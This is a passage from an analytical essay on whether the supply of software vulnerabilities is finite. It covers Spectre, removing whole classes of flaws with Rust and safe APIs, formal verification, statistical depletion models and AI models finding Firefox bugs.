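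Fogh (2018) explains the coincidence in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* by saying the flaw was "ripe". Fogh had nearly found Meltdown himself and published a failed attempt in July 2017. He compares research on processors to mapping unknown territory: everyone starts from the same published map and so arrives at the same frontier. Around 2005, researchers learned to extract secrets by timing the cache. In 2013, others noticed that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden read before blocking it. By the end of 2016, researchers also knew that the processor's guesses leak information. Meltdown was then the one blank spot left in a well-explored area, though Fogh thinks most researchers didn't expect to find anything there.

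The discoveries were not entirely independent, though. The Taipei Times reports that the team in Graz, Austria, wondered why technology companies were pushing so hard to add a defensive patch to Linux, and concluded that somebody must have found a much more serious attack. The patch revealed the flaw before anyone announced it, as may have happened with Log4j.

Researchers have been finding variants ever since. They had found seven more by November 2018 (Schneier on Security, *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, 2018). In August 2026, two MIT researchers got around Intel's and AMD's defenses and read a Linux password file in 18 minutes (Bada, *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, 2026). Another variant, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, appeared the next month (Kovacs, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*,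 2026).

The Spectre variants have a lot in common, though the supply of them looks endless. Surveys classify them by the kind of guess they exploit, as *dfence* (2026) notes, and a processor that never guessed would be immune to all of them. It would also be much slower, so chipmakers keep the guessing and block particular attacks. Newer designs therefore have the same problem. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that some chips based on RISC-V, a younger processor architecture, are vulnerable to all the major variants. Spectre is therefore better evidence that removing some classes of flaw has serious drawbacks than that new classes keep appearing.

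New classes of vulnerability appear from time to time, however. Researchers have learned to extract secrets from a device's electromagnetic radiation and the noise it makes, as well as from its power consumption. People can also create vulnerabilities by changing what a system is supposed to do. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks. If its owner intended to run a public service but then decides to serve only one company, answering everyone becomes a vulnerability, even though nobody has changed the code.

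Spectre counted as a flaw without any change of rules, because everyone already wanted programs to keep their secrets. It had existed since the 1990s, but no estimate of the stock of flaws included it. Geer's frog method, which compares the results of two searches, would have missed it too, because neither search would have found flaws of that kind. Bostrom raises a similar worry about technology as a whole when he describes humanity drawing inventions from an urn without knowing which are dangerous.

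We can't infer from a few cases how often new classes of flaw will appear. Spectre suggests that they may take a long time to find, since about twelve years of published research led up to it. But a single one can matter a great deal. Spectre was already in billions of devices when someone first understood it, and no patch to any one program could remove it.

### From no guarantee to no end

These arguments make it very hard to promise that a search for flaws is complete. A general method can't certify every program, and a certificate for one program covers only the kinds of flaw its creators thought of. But for the supply of high-leverage vulnerabilities to be endless, new ones would have to keep turning up in widely shared systems, at least as fast as defenders close them and at a price attackers can pay. A theorem about arbitrary programs is not evidence about those rates, and neither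 is a program built to produce flaws.

Suppose a browser once had 300 severe flaws that cost $50,000 each to find, and now has three that cost $10 million each. Its maker still can't certify that it is free of flaws, but far fewer attackers can afford to break in.

Spring leaves open whether defenders can make flaws cost more to find than they are worth to an attacker. He suspects the market works against this, because the price of flaws rises as they become scarce, until somebody finds it worthwhile to search again. That seems right as long as some buyers will pay almost anything, as a few governments might.

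## The view that whole classes of flaw should be removed instead

Both camps assume defenders will search for flaws one at a time, and they disagree about whether the search can end. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (July 2026) that searching for individual flaws is the wrong task. Gaynor thinks the main value of finding a flaw is learning which mistake a project's tools should have made impossible.

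Software teams plan for the number of flaw reports they usually receive. When a new technique multiplies that number, as fuzzing once did and AI has now done, their routines for sorting flaws, fixing them and releasing the fixes break down. If a team can fix 20 flaws a month and reports jump from 10 a month to 100, the backlog grows by 80 a month. The team is in effect fixing a random sample and hoping that attackers miss the rest. A larger team might clear the backlog by dropping its other projects, but its programmers would still make the same kinds of mistakes in new code.

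### One function for thousands of flaws

Gaynor helped a team that maintained an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines. Its pages built database commands by joining pieces of text. For example, a page might insert the name a visitor typed into the command "find the customer called ...", so a visitor who typed a name followed by a second command could make the database carry out both. Almost every database command in the application had this injection flaw. This flaw and a similar one, in which a page treats a visitor's text as part of its own code, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerabilities.

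Because reviewing every command would have taken far too long, the team wrote one function, SQLExecute, which passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. They converted every page to use it, often by automatic search and replace, and this removed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two. They also added a check that rejects any new code that accesses the database another way.

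The check matters as much as the conversion, because it reduces the number of new vulnerabilities. In the earlier example, 100 new vulnerabilities a year kept the stock at 500. If 70 of those 100 belong to one class and the check blocks that class, the stock settles at 150. To get the same result by searching, defenders would have to close two thirds of the stock every year instead of a fifth.

Teams with a huge backlog object that they have no time to remove whole classes of flaw. Gaynor replies that they should accept slightly slower repairs for a while and make the larger change in small steps that are each useful. This seems right if a few causes explain most of the backlog, but wrong if each flaw has a different cause. He judges that all of the top three causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and six of the top ten, could be removed with such changes. That is encouraging,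 although this count doesn't measure the share of attacks those causes explain.

Sometimes the rule can be enforced outside the program. The Log4j attack required the victim's machine to fetch a program from the attacker's server. Niels Provos, then head of security at the payments company Stripe, told Resilient Cyber that he took the whole three-day weekend off during the Log4j emergency. Stripe's servers could contact only approved addresses, so the download would have failed. The flaw was still there, but his team could patch it on its own schedule.

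### Languages that rule out memory errors

The largest experiment in removing a class of flaw concerns memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the space set aside for some data, or keep using memory after releasing it. The neighboring or reused memory may hold something important, such as the location of the next instruction to run. An attacker who can overwrite this information may be able to take over the program.

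Rust, a newer language, prevents this in several ways. The program checks the length of a list before using an item from it, and stops if the item would be beyond the end. Each piece of memory has a single owner within the program, and the program releases the memory when that owner is no longer in use. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects any code that might use the memory afterwards. It also rejects code in which one part of a program could change data while another part is using it. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for jobs such as controlling hardware.

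These rules cover much of what worried Chauvin about search. Two of his three exceptions were use-after-free flaws and race conditions. Safe Rust prevents use-after-free flaws and races over a program's own memory.

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, and The Hacker News (2025) puts their number at 223. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, and Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) projected 36 memory errors for the full year. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, so the decline did not extend to other classes as a whole.

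Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains the fast decline by the age of that code. Its engineers model vulnerabilities as having a half-life, like radioactive atoms:

*flaws left after t years = flaws at the start × e^(−t/λ)*

Here λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Google's simulation uses 2.5 years, which leaves about 14% of flaws after five years, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source projects give a factor of 3.4. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, and a company that writes its new code in a safe language can leave the old code alone as its flaws become fewer. Google advises against rewriting everything, since the benefit shrinks as code ages, and prefers to make it easy for old and new languages to work together.

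The model has a weakness, though, because a flaw's lifetime can be measured only once it is found, so the average leaves out flaws that are still hidden. With λ at 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 49,000 would survive for 27 years, as the OpenBSD flaw did. AI also found very old flaws in Firefox and FFmpeg. None of these programs is Android, but the finds suggest that easy flaws disappear quickly while hard ones remain for decades. If so, old code holds more flaws than the formula implies, and rewriting the most exposed parts would help more than Google thought in 2024. Android's own figures may soon test this. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports nearly as many fixes in one month as there were memory errors in all of 2019. If many of those fixes are for old memory errors, the half-life looked short partly because earlier searches missed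 them.

The evidence about Rust itself is stronger. By November 2025, Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and it caught that one before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if they have missed twenty others, the rate would be about 4 per million, more than 200 times lower than in C and C++.

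About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as flawed as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that Rust leaves most of its checks on even in unsafe blocks, and that programmers review those blocks more carefully. Google's engineers also spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ ones, and undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

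Removing flaws can reduce attackers' success more than proportionally, because an attack often requires several flaws. Suppose an attacker must get through four layers of protection, and each layer independently has a 90% chance of containing a usable flaw. The attacker succeeds 66% of the time. If the chance falls to 30% per layer, the attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time.

### What a safe language lets through

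Unix systems use small commands for jobs such as copying and deleting files. The usual versions come from the GNU project and are written in C. Programmers have rewritten them in Rust under the name uutils, and Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, now ships many of the new versions. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that an outside audit found 113 issues in the Rust versions, 44 of which received CVEs.

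None of the 44 flaws was a memory error, as corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out, whereas the GNU versions have had many in recent years. The audit could have missed some, and people have had forty years to find flaws in the GNU code. Still, the rewrite seems to have prevented memory errors, as Rust is designed to do.

The largest group of flaws involved timing. For example, the command for installing files deleted any old file at the destination and then created a new one. Between those two steps, an attacker who could write to the folder could put a link to the system's password file there. If the command was running with an administrator's powers, it would then overwrite the password file. Rust controls what happens in a program's own memory, but other programs can change the file system at any moment. Because of these timing flaws, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU commands for copying,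 moving and deleting files.

Other flaws appeared because the new commands behaved differently from the old ones. Typing "kill -1" in the GNU version prompts the user to specify which process to signal, but the Rust version sent a stop signal to every process the user could see. The rewrite therefore removed one class of flaw but introduced others, although Canonical says developers have since fixed the vast majority of them.

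### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can remove more classes of flaw. Engineers describe mathematically what a program should do and prove that the code does it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a general method that works for every program, and the engineers need a proof for just one.

The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose main job is to keep other programs apart. Its engineers proved that the C code can do only what a specification of the system permits. On some processors, the proof extends to the machine code that runs. They also proved that the specification never lets one program change another's data without permission, so the same holds for the code. Buffer overflows are impossible too, since the specification contains no such behavior.

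In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found seL4's verified C code departing from its specification. People have found defects in versions of seL4 that lack a full proof, such as the multicore version. They have also found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proof doesn't cover, including startup code and assumptions about how the hardware behaves.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these gaps. On ARM processors, the engineers take about 340 lines of low-level code on trust, along with about 1,200 lines that start the system. Devices that can write directly to memory must behave properly. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, which is how Spectre leaks them. And a specification can faithfully describe something that users didn't want, so the developers still test verified code to see whether it does what they intended.

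*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an experiment in which an AI agent attacked a verified program at these edges. Ten other agents had written a version of the compression library zlib and used a proof checker called Lean to prove that unpacking compressed data always returns the original, for anything under a gigabyte. The attacking agent received the code without its proofs and ran it on 105 million unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that all Lean programs use. When a program requested nearly the largest possible amount of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes, the total wrapped around, and the program got about 23 bytes. A 156-byte file could trigger the overflow.

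This vulnerability was potentially far-reaching, because every Lean program relied on the same runtime. Lean proofs also depend on a shared checker, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Verification therefore concentrates the remaining risk in a small amount of code that many people trust. That code deserves an unusually thorough search for flaws, and running important proofs through a second, independent checker helps.

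### What AI does to the price

Proving software correct used to be too expensive for almost everyone. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original work on seL4 took about 20 person-years and produced some 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The paper's own model, which is small enough to run on local machines, proved 52% of 660 theorems taken from the project. Larger systems do better on other software. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites an agent that proved 94% of the goals in one benchmark, and *RAIN* (2026) reports over 90% on a project published after its language model was released. The first of these papers estimates that proving everything in seL4 again would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on another agent's average cost of $12.60 per goal. The estimate excludes the work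 of deciding what to prove, which people had already done.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT also verified a kernel, with AI agents writing the proofs. The kernel was xv6, a small Unix-like system of 6,657 lines, and the work took 102 days, or about seven person-months if both researchers worked full time. xv6 wasn't designed for verification, and they found 11 bugs in it. Their proof covers startup code and devices that write to memory, which seL4's engineers had to assume were correct. It doesn't show that programs will keep making progress, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. They also found a bug in the official processor model that their proof relies on.

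The agents needed a lot of direction. The researchers wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate steps. If effort grew in proportion to code, a million-line program would take them 42 years. More people and better agents would shorten that, but for now it makes sense to start with small, widely shared code. One example is Microsoft's core cryptographic library, which engineers have rewritten in Rust so that a tool can translate it into a form suited to proof (Lean, 2026).

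Translation into safe languages is already cheap. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed at most eleven short human interventions. For one program, the team first put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the C code, and the Rust translation did not contain the memory errors among them.

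Their figures imply an average of very roughly $100 per thousand lines, so translating the Linux kernel's some 45 million lines with AI would cost about $4.5 million. The difficulty is getting the translation to behave like the original. All six translations passed every test that the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of the tests hidden from them. Nobody would install a kernel that failed a tenth of its tests, and even small differences in behavior can be vulnerabilities, as the uutils audit showed. Most of the translations also ran about 30% to 50% slower.

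A cheaper option is to leave the C library in place and put a safe Rust layer around it. New programs can then use the library without adding memory errors of their own, but any flaws inside it remain. *Crustify* (2026) reports that wrapping functions and other symbols cost about $52 per thousand lines of C, and wrapping each data type cost another $4.63. Review made up roughly half of the agents' total cost.

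### Code that AI writes

The same agents are changing the inflow of new flaws, which is the number of new lines of code multiplied by the flaws per line. If AI triples the amount of new code, flaws per line must fall by two thirds to keep the inflow steady.

It is unclear whether they are falling. In one discouraging example, Provos asked a model to add a feature to a carefully structured project that had ready-made functions for checking that users were logged in. The model wrote its own code from scratch instead of using them. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens. The hidden tests used by Wang and colleagues do provide a rate, and they show that agents make many mistakes that the visible tests don't catch. But a failed test need not be a security flaw, and human translators might have failed some of them too. A fair comparison would give people and models the same tasks in the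 same language, and count the vulnerabilities left after ordinary review.

Removing classes of flaw makes the answer matter less. Even a model that makes mistakes can't add a use-after-free flaw in safe Rust, because the compiler will reject it, and a rule like Gaynor's would have blocked the code that Provos's model wrote. ISRG's Josh Aas also expects models to work better in languages with more constraints. AI could therefore make strict rules more attractive, since a model can keep rewriting its code without tiring until the compiler accepts it.

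### Old code and old mistakes

Some flaws don't belong to any class that a rule can remove. A programmer may forget to stop managers from approving their own expenses, and no programming language could detect the omission. The Log4j flaw is harder to classify. Log4j is written in Java, which prevents memory errors, and its lookup feature worked as intended. A rule against treating outside text as instructions would have prevented the attack, but someone would have had to realize that a logging tool needed it.

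Replacement is also slow. Android took six years to bring memory errors below a fifth of its vulnerabilities, even though Google controls much of the code and can pay for the work. The Linux kernel has over 90,000 lines of Rust, about 0.2% of the total according to *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026). Some of that Rust handles data from untrusted sources, so it protects more than its size suggests. Even so, defenders will have to keep searching the remaining C code for many years.

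A class of flaw can persist for decades after programmers learn how to prevent it. Injection, for example, can be prevented by keeping commands and data apart, yet it still makes up a large share of the 2026 register by Securin's count. Provos blames incentives. He thinks companies do just enough to avoid looking negligent, and that regulation that holds them accountable, such as the European Union's NIS2 rules, would change this more than better tools would.

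## Whether flaws in a fixed program run out

Much old code will stay in use for decades, so defenders need to know whether searching it makes flaws rarer. If a program is changed only to fix flaws and people keep searching it the same way, each fix should leave fewer flaws to find, and discoveries should slow. Researchers looked for this slowdown in public records long before AI could search for flaws, and they disagreed about whether it occurred.

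### Looking for a slowdown

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the great effort that people put into finding vulnerabilities was making software any safer. He used a standard model of software reliability, in which people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number that remain:

*flaws found per month = N × b × e^(−bt)*

Here N is the number of flaws at release, t is the number of months since then, and b is the fraction of the remaining flaws that people find each month. If N is 100 and b is 2%, people find two flaws in the first month. About three years later, half the flaws are gone, so people find one a month. If the number found each month never falls, b is practically zero and N is practically infinite.

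Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a US government database of vulnerabilities. He followed one release each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then grouped flaws from a larger set of programs by the year they entered the software. Only 1999, of the four years he tested, showed a significant decline. All 1,391 flaws pooled together showed a decline with a half-life of about 2.5 years, but pooling exaggerates the decline. A program released in 2000 can't have a five-year-old flaw in 2002, so old flaws look rarer than they are.

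If finding flaws doesn't reduce the number that remain, publishing them mostly helps attackers. Rescorla therefore suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching faster and recovering from attacks, though he said the evidence was too weak to show that searching for flaws was a bad idea. Princeton CITP's *An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs*, a blog post about his paper, went further, concluding that "patching is just a treadmill and not a road to better security".

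The data don't support that. The estimated rate of discovery fell in three of the four operating systems, and the best-fitting curves for FreeBSD and Red Hat imply half-lives of about two years, but the samples were too small to distinguish these declines from chance. In the comments under the post, Rescorla compared his result to a drug trial that detects no effect, after which researchers usually try a more sensitive study.

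Ozment and Schechter did such a study on OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine* (2006). ICAT often listed only the recent versions of a program that someone had tested, and its dates could be months off. Ozment and Schechter instead used OpenBSD's history of code changes to determine when each flaw entered the system and when it was repaired. They identified 140 vulnerabilities found between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 (62%) were already in the code when the period began.

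Only those 87 bear on this question, because they come from a fixed body of code. These old flaws slowly became rarer. Searchers reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In the only one of seven models that fitted the data well, the rate fell from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42 days.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, counted fixes rather than reports of vulnerabilities in Mozilla's programs and two Apache servers, httpd and Tomcat. They could match 292 vulnerability reports to the code changes that fixed them for Mozilla, 66 for httpd and 21 for Tomcat. If easy flaws were running out, fixes should have become less frequent. In httpd the rate was roughly flat from 2007, and in Tomcat it rose. Mozilla's rate fell by 93%, but its developers were moving to a new code repository at the time, and the study covered only the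 old one. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that the supply of easily fixable vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out yet.

### Why the results conflict

Neuhaus and Plattner also counted flaws in new code, as they point out, whereas Ozment and Schechter found a decline only in old flaws. This makes a large difference even within OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter's figures imply that developers repaired about eight old flaws per release in the first seven releases and four per release in the last eight. For flaws of all ages, the averages were about ten and eight. The overall decline was much smaller because developers were adding new flaws while they removed old ones.

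The studies also counted different things. One Mozilla security advisory required 85 code changes because developers used it for almost any crash that involved corrupted memory. Neuhaus and Plattner could not match 68 of Tomcat's 89 reports to a fix, including every report from 2007 or earlier. With those early years missing, an apparent rise is hard to interpret. Ozment and Schechter merged closely related flaws found within a few days of each other, and they counted each bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one flaw. They acknowledge that the bundling may make the supply of flaws seem to shrink faster than it did.

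The most serious problem is that none of the three studies could measure how hard people were searching. Roughly:

*flaws found = effort × flaws remaining × chance of finding each one per unit of effort*

The rate of discovery can stay constant while the number of flaws falls. Suppose a program has 400 flaws and 100 people are searching it, each with a 0.1% chance per year of finding any given flaw. They find about 40 in the first year. If the number of flaws later falls to 200 and the number of searchers doubles, they still find about 40 a year. A reader of the Princeton post compared this to a water tap, whose steady flow doesn't show that there is an infinite amount of water in the pipe. Rescorla replied that in most standard models the rate of discovery falls with the density of bugs, so a constant rate suggests a very large pool. That is correct if effort is constant. He thought the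 overall level of bug finding had been fairly stable from 1999 to 2003, but his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

Reports of flaws can also decline because people lose interest in an aging operating system and fewer of them search it, even though the flaws are still there. This could explain some of the decline in OpenBSD reports. I know of no way to rule it out from the reports alone, since they don't record how long anyone searched. The OpenBSD study is still the best of the three on this question, because it dates each flaw from the code itself and separates old flaws from new ones.

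### Why each new flaw costs more

Experiments on testing avoid the problem of unknown effort, because researchers can count the tests. The simplest theory says that a bug which one test in a thousand triggers will probably survive a hundred tests and will almost certainly not survive ten thousand. If all bugs were like this one, failures would drop off steeply after a few thousand tests. In large systems they don't. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain why the failure rate usually falls only in proportion to the amount of testing:

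*chance that the next test fails ≈ k ÷ t*

Here t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant that depends on the program and the scope of the testing. The relationship holds because bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Suppose a program has ten bugs that each make one test in 100 fail, ten that each make one in 1,000 fail, ten that each make one in 10,000 fail, and so on. After 500 tests, the first ten are nearly all gone, and about one test in 130 still fails, mostly because of the second ten. After 5,000 tests, the second ten are nearly all gone, and about one test in 1,300 fails. Ten times as much testing has cut the failure rate to a tenth and removed about ten more bugs, and removing the next ten will take 50,000 tests in total.

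This result matches what Adams had earlier measured in IBM's mainframe operating systems. It also means that engineers who want software to run for 10,000 hours between failures must test it for at least about that long. Brady and colleagues call their result a version of Murphy's law, because testing removes the fewest bugs that would let the program pass the tests.

A bug that occurs on one random input in a billion will hardly ever affect an ordinary user, but an attacker who knows about it can supply that input every time. A low failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain.

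Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern in automated search. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They calculated the effect of adding machines by compressing the timeline of each run, so that 512 machines did in one minute what one machine did in 512 minutes. This assumes the machines share all information without overhead, which makes the results optimistic.

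One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to rediscover a set of known vulnerabilities, and 512 machines would have taken less than a minute. Finding additional flaws was much harder, since each doubling of the number of machines added only about the same number of new ones. If one doubling finds one new flaw, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many machines, and twenty more takes about a million times as many. Brady's formula implies the same pattern, because a failure rate of *k ÷ t* yields an equal number of bugs each time the total amount of testing doubles.

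Böhme and Falk describe a hypothetical case in which Google runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines and no longer finds bugs. Google then rents 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would now need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Google is very well protected against this attacker, but only because it ran the fuzzer first. Otherwise, anyone could find the easy bugs with a few machines.

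The effort needed to find each new flaw rises only if some flaws are harder to find than others. If all were equally hard to find, a fuzzer with somewhat more machines would go from finding hardly any to finding nearly all. A slowdown also does not always continue. In a three-month run on the library libxml2, the fuzzer explored new parts of the code slowly at first and then suddenly sped up. Presumably it had got past some obstacle, though Böhme and Falk don't identify one.

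### Estimating what is left

Defenders would like to know how many flaws remain without having to find them all. Besides counting marked frogs, Geer describes a method that needs only a single team. The team hunts frogs for a fixed time, keeps what it catches, and later hunts again for the same length of time. Suppose it catches 78 frogs and then 57. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs in the pond, that fraction must be 1 − 57/78, or about 27%, because the second catch is smaller only by the share of frogs that the first hunt removed. The original number was then:

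*N = 78² ÷ (78 − 57) ≈ 290*

The team has removed 135 frogs, so about 155 are left. If the second catch had been as large as the first, the formula would have divided by zero, giving an infinite estimate. Rescorla's reasoning works the same way, and both fail if the second search involves more effort than the first.

Geer suggests applying this method to the OpenBSD data, because repairing a flaw removes it from those left to find. With 58 old flaws reported in the first half and 28 in the second, the formula gives a total of 112, of which 25 would remain. But small changes in the data change the estimate a lot. If eight of the first-half reports had come in the second half, the total would have been 179, with 92 remaining. Ozment and Schechter used their fitted model instead and estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which implies that about 42 remained.

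An earlier forecast for OpenBSD shows how wrong such numbers can be. In Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), two models fitted the record of the 39 vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD 2.2 by May 2000. One model gave an estimate of 4 remaining flaws, with a 95% confidence interval that went up to 18, and the other gave about 11. But in Ozment and Schechter's later data, for a version released six months after 2.2, developers repaired 60 more old flaws between mid-2000 and late 2005. The later study drew on more databases and may have covered somewhat more code, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Ozment has since replaced the forecast with the later analysis, which shows slower depletion.

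Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, identified part of the problem. The models assume that one discovery doesn't affect the next, but some kinds of flaw in OpenBSD were found in clusters, as one would expect if a new kind of flaw or a new tool sends many people looking for the same thing. He therefore chose not to fit a model to the data, though he still found that discoveries were slowing down.

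With n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of flaws that two searchers find, and m for the overlap, the marked-frog estimate is:

*N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

This estimate can be far too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a searcher has an 80% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. Two searchers would each find about 80 easy flaws and 18 hard ones, or 98 flaws. They would have about 64 easy flaws in common and usually no hard ones. The formula gives 98 × 98 ÷ 64, or about 150 flaws, but the program has 1,000.

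The single-team method gives the same wrong answer. The first hunt removes 98 flaws, including most of the easy ones, and the second finds only about 34, so the estimate is 98² ÷ (98 − 34), which is again about 150. This is no coincidence. If p is the chance that one search finds a particular flaw, and all searches are equally good, then both formulas on average come to roughly

*(sum of p over all flaws)² ÷ (sum of p² over all flaws)*

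This estimate equals the true number if p is the same for every flaw, and is smaller otherwise. Results from Brady and from Böhme and Falk suggest that p varies enormously, so the estimate could be far too low.

Geer cites a remedy from research on software design reviews, which is to sort flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. In the example, this works perfectly for the easy flaws. For the hard ones, the expected overlap is 0.36 of a flaw, so the two searchers will usually have none in common and the formula will give no answer. Estimating the number of hard flaws would require far more searching or many more searchers. The estimate can also be too high. If two teams agree to search different halves of a program, they will find no flaws in common, however few there are.

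Both methods still have some use. If two searchers examine the same code in the same way and find mostly different flaws, many flaws probably remain. A large overlap between their findings is much weaker evidence that few remain.

### When a method runs dry

A method that has stopped finding flaws in one program may still find thousands in others. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) ran two standard fuzzers for three days each on programs from Ubuntu and found 4,908 bugs in 675 of them. It excluded programs in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, because Google had already fuzzed them so extensively that a few more days seemed very unlikely to reveal anything new. For practical purposes, fuzzing does seem to use up the bugs it can find, but many programs have never been fuzzed that much.

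A better fuzzer can start finding new bugs again in a program that people have fuzzed heavily. *FishFuzz* (2022) describes a fuzzer that directs its effort differently. In week-long runs on 28 programs, many of which earlier researchers had tested, it found 25 new bugs, 18 of them confirmed as CVEs. It found one bug in less than a day, in a program that others had fuzzed for the equivalent of eight weeks. Brady and colleagues had noticed a similar effect with human testers. When one team reached diminishing returns and passed the software to another tester, the new tester often found important bugs quite quickly.

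So when discoveries become rare, defenders learn that the program has few flaws left that their method can find. Suppose a program has 300 flaws, of which a certain fuzzer can reach 100, and the developers run it until they have fixed 95. Attackers who rely on the same fuzzer can now find only five flaws, probably the hardest ones for it to reach. This is a lot of progress, because many attackers use standard tools. But an attacker with a different method may be able to find some of the other 200, and the developers couldn't tell from the fuzzer's results that those flaws exist.

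The best check on whether a program's flaws are running out is to search it again with a method that misses different kinds of flaws. If the second method finds few, those that remain must be hard to find with either method. This is much better evidence of safety than finding few in another month of the same search. AI found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which had been fuzzed for years, but only one minor flaw in curl.

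## Whether stronger searchers keep finding new flaws

A better AI model may work like a new method of search. If so, defenders could fix everything one model finds and still be exposed to flaws the next one finds. One way to test this is to have several models search the same program in turn and see how much the later ones find. Nobody has done this under controlled conditions, but something close to it happened with Firefox and the Linux kernel in 2026.

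### Firefox from February to November

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released before Mythos Preview. The model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025, so Mozilla must have fixed a little over 70 that year.

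Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws by April, twelve times as many as Opus, but the searches differed in more than the model. Mozilla had also built software that directed its models to chosen parts of the code, had them produce a test case for each suspected flaw, and removed false alarms and duplicates. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* treats this software as central to the result. The Opus search also lasted only two weeks.

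People kept finding serious flaws after April. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) counts 42 vulnerabilities in the bulletin for Firefox 152, released in June. In its advisory for that release, Mozilla (2026) credits outside researchers with finding high-severity flaws in the networking, audio and graphics code. In July, Mozilla fixed two use-after-free flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. In August, Mozilla credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding two more use-after-free flaws, both in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

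Firefox 159 followed on October 27 with fixes for 167 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 as high severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low. Nine days later OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber and said the model had found 81 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated all 81 high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

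Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159, so the 81 and the 167 overlap and should not be added together. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes all 167 to OpenAI's tools in its headline, but only dozens in the article text.

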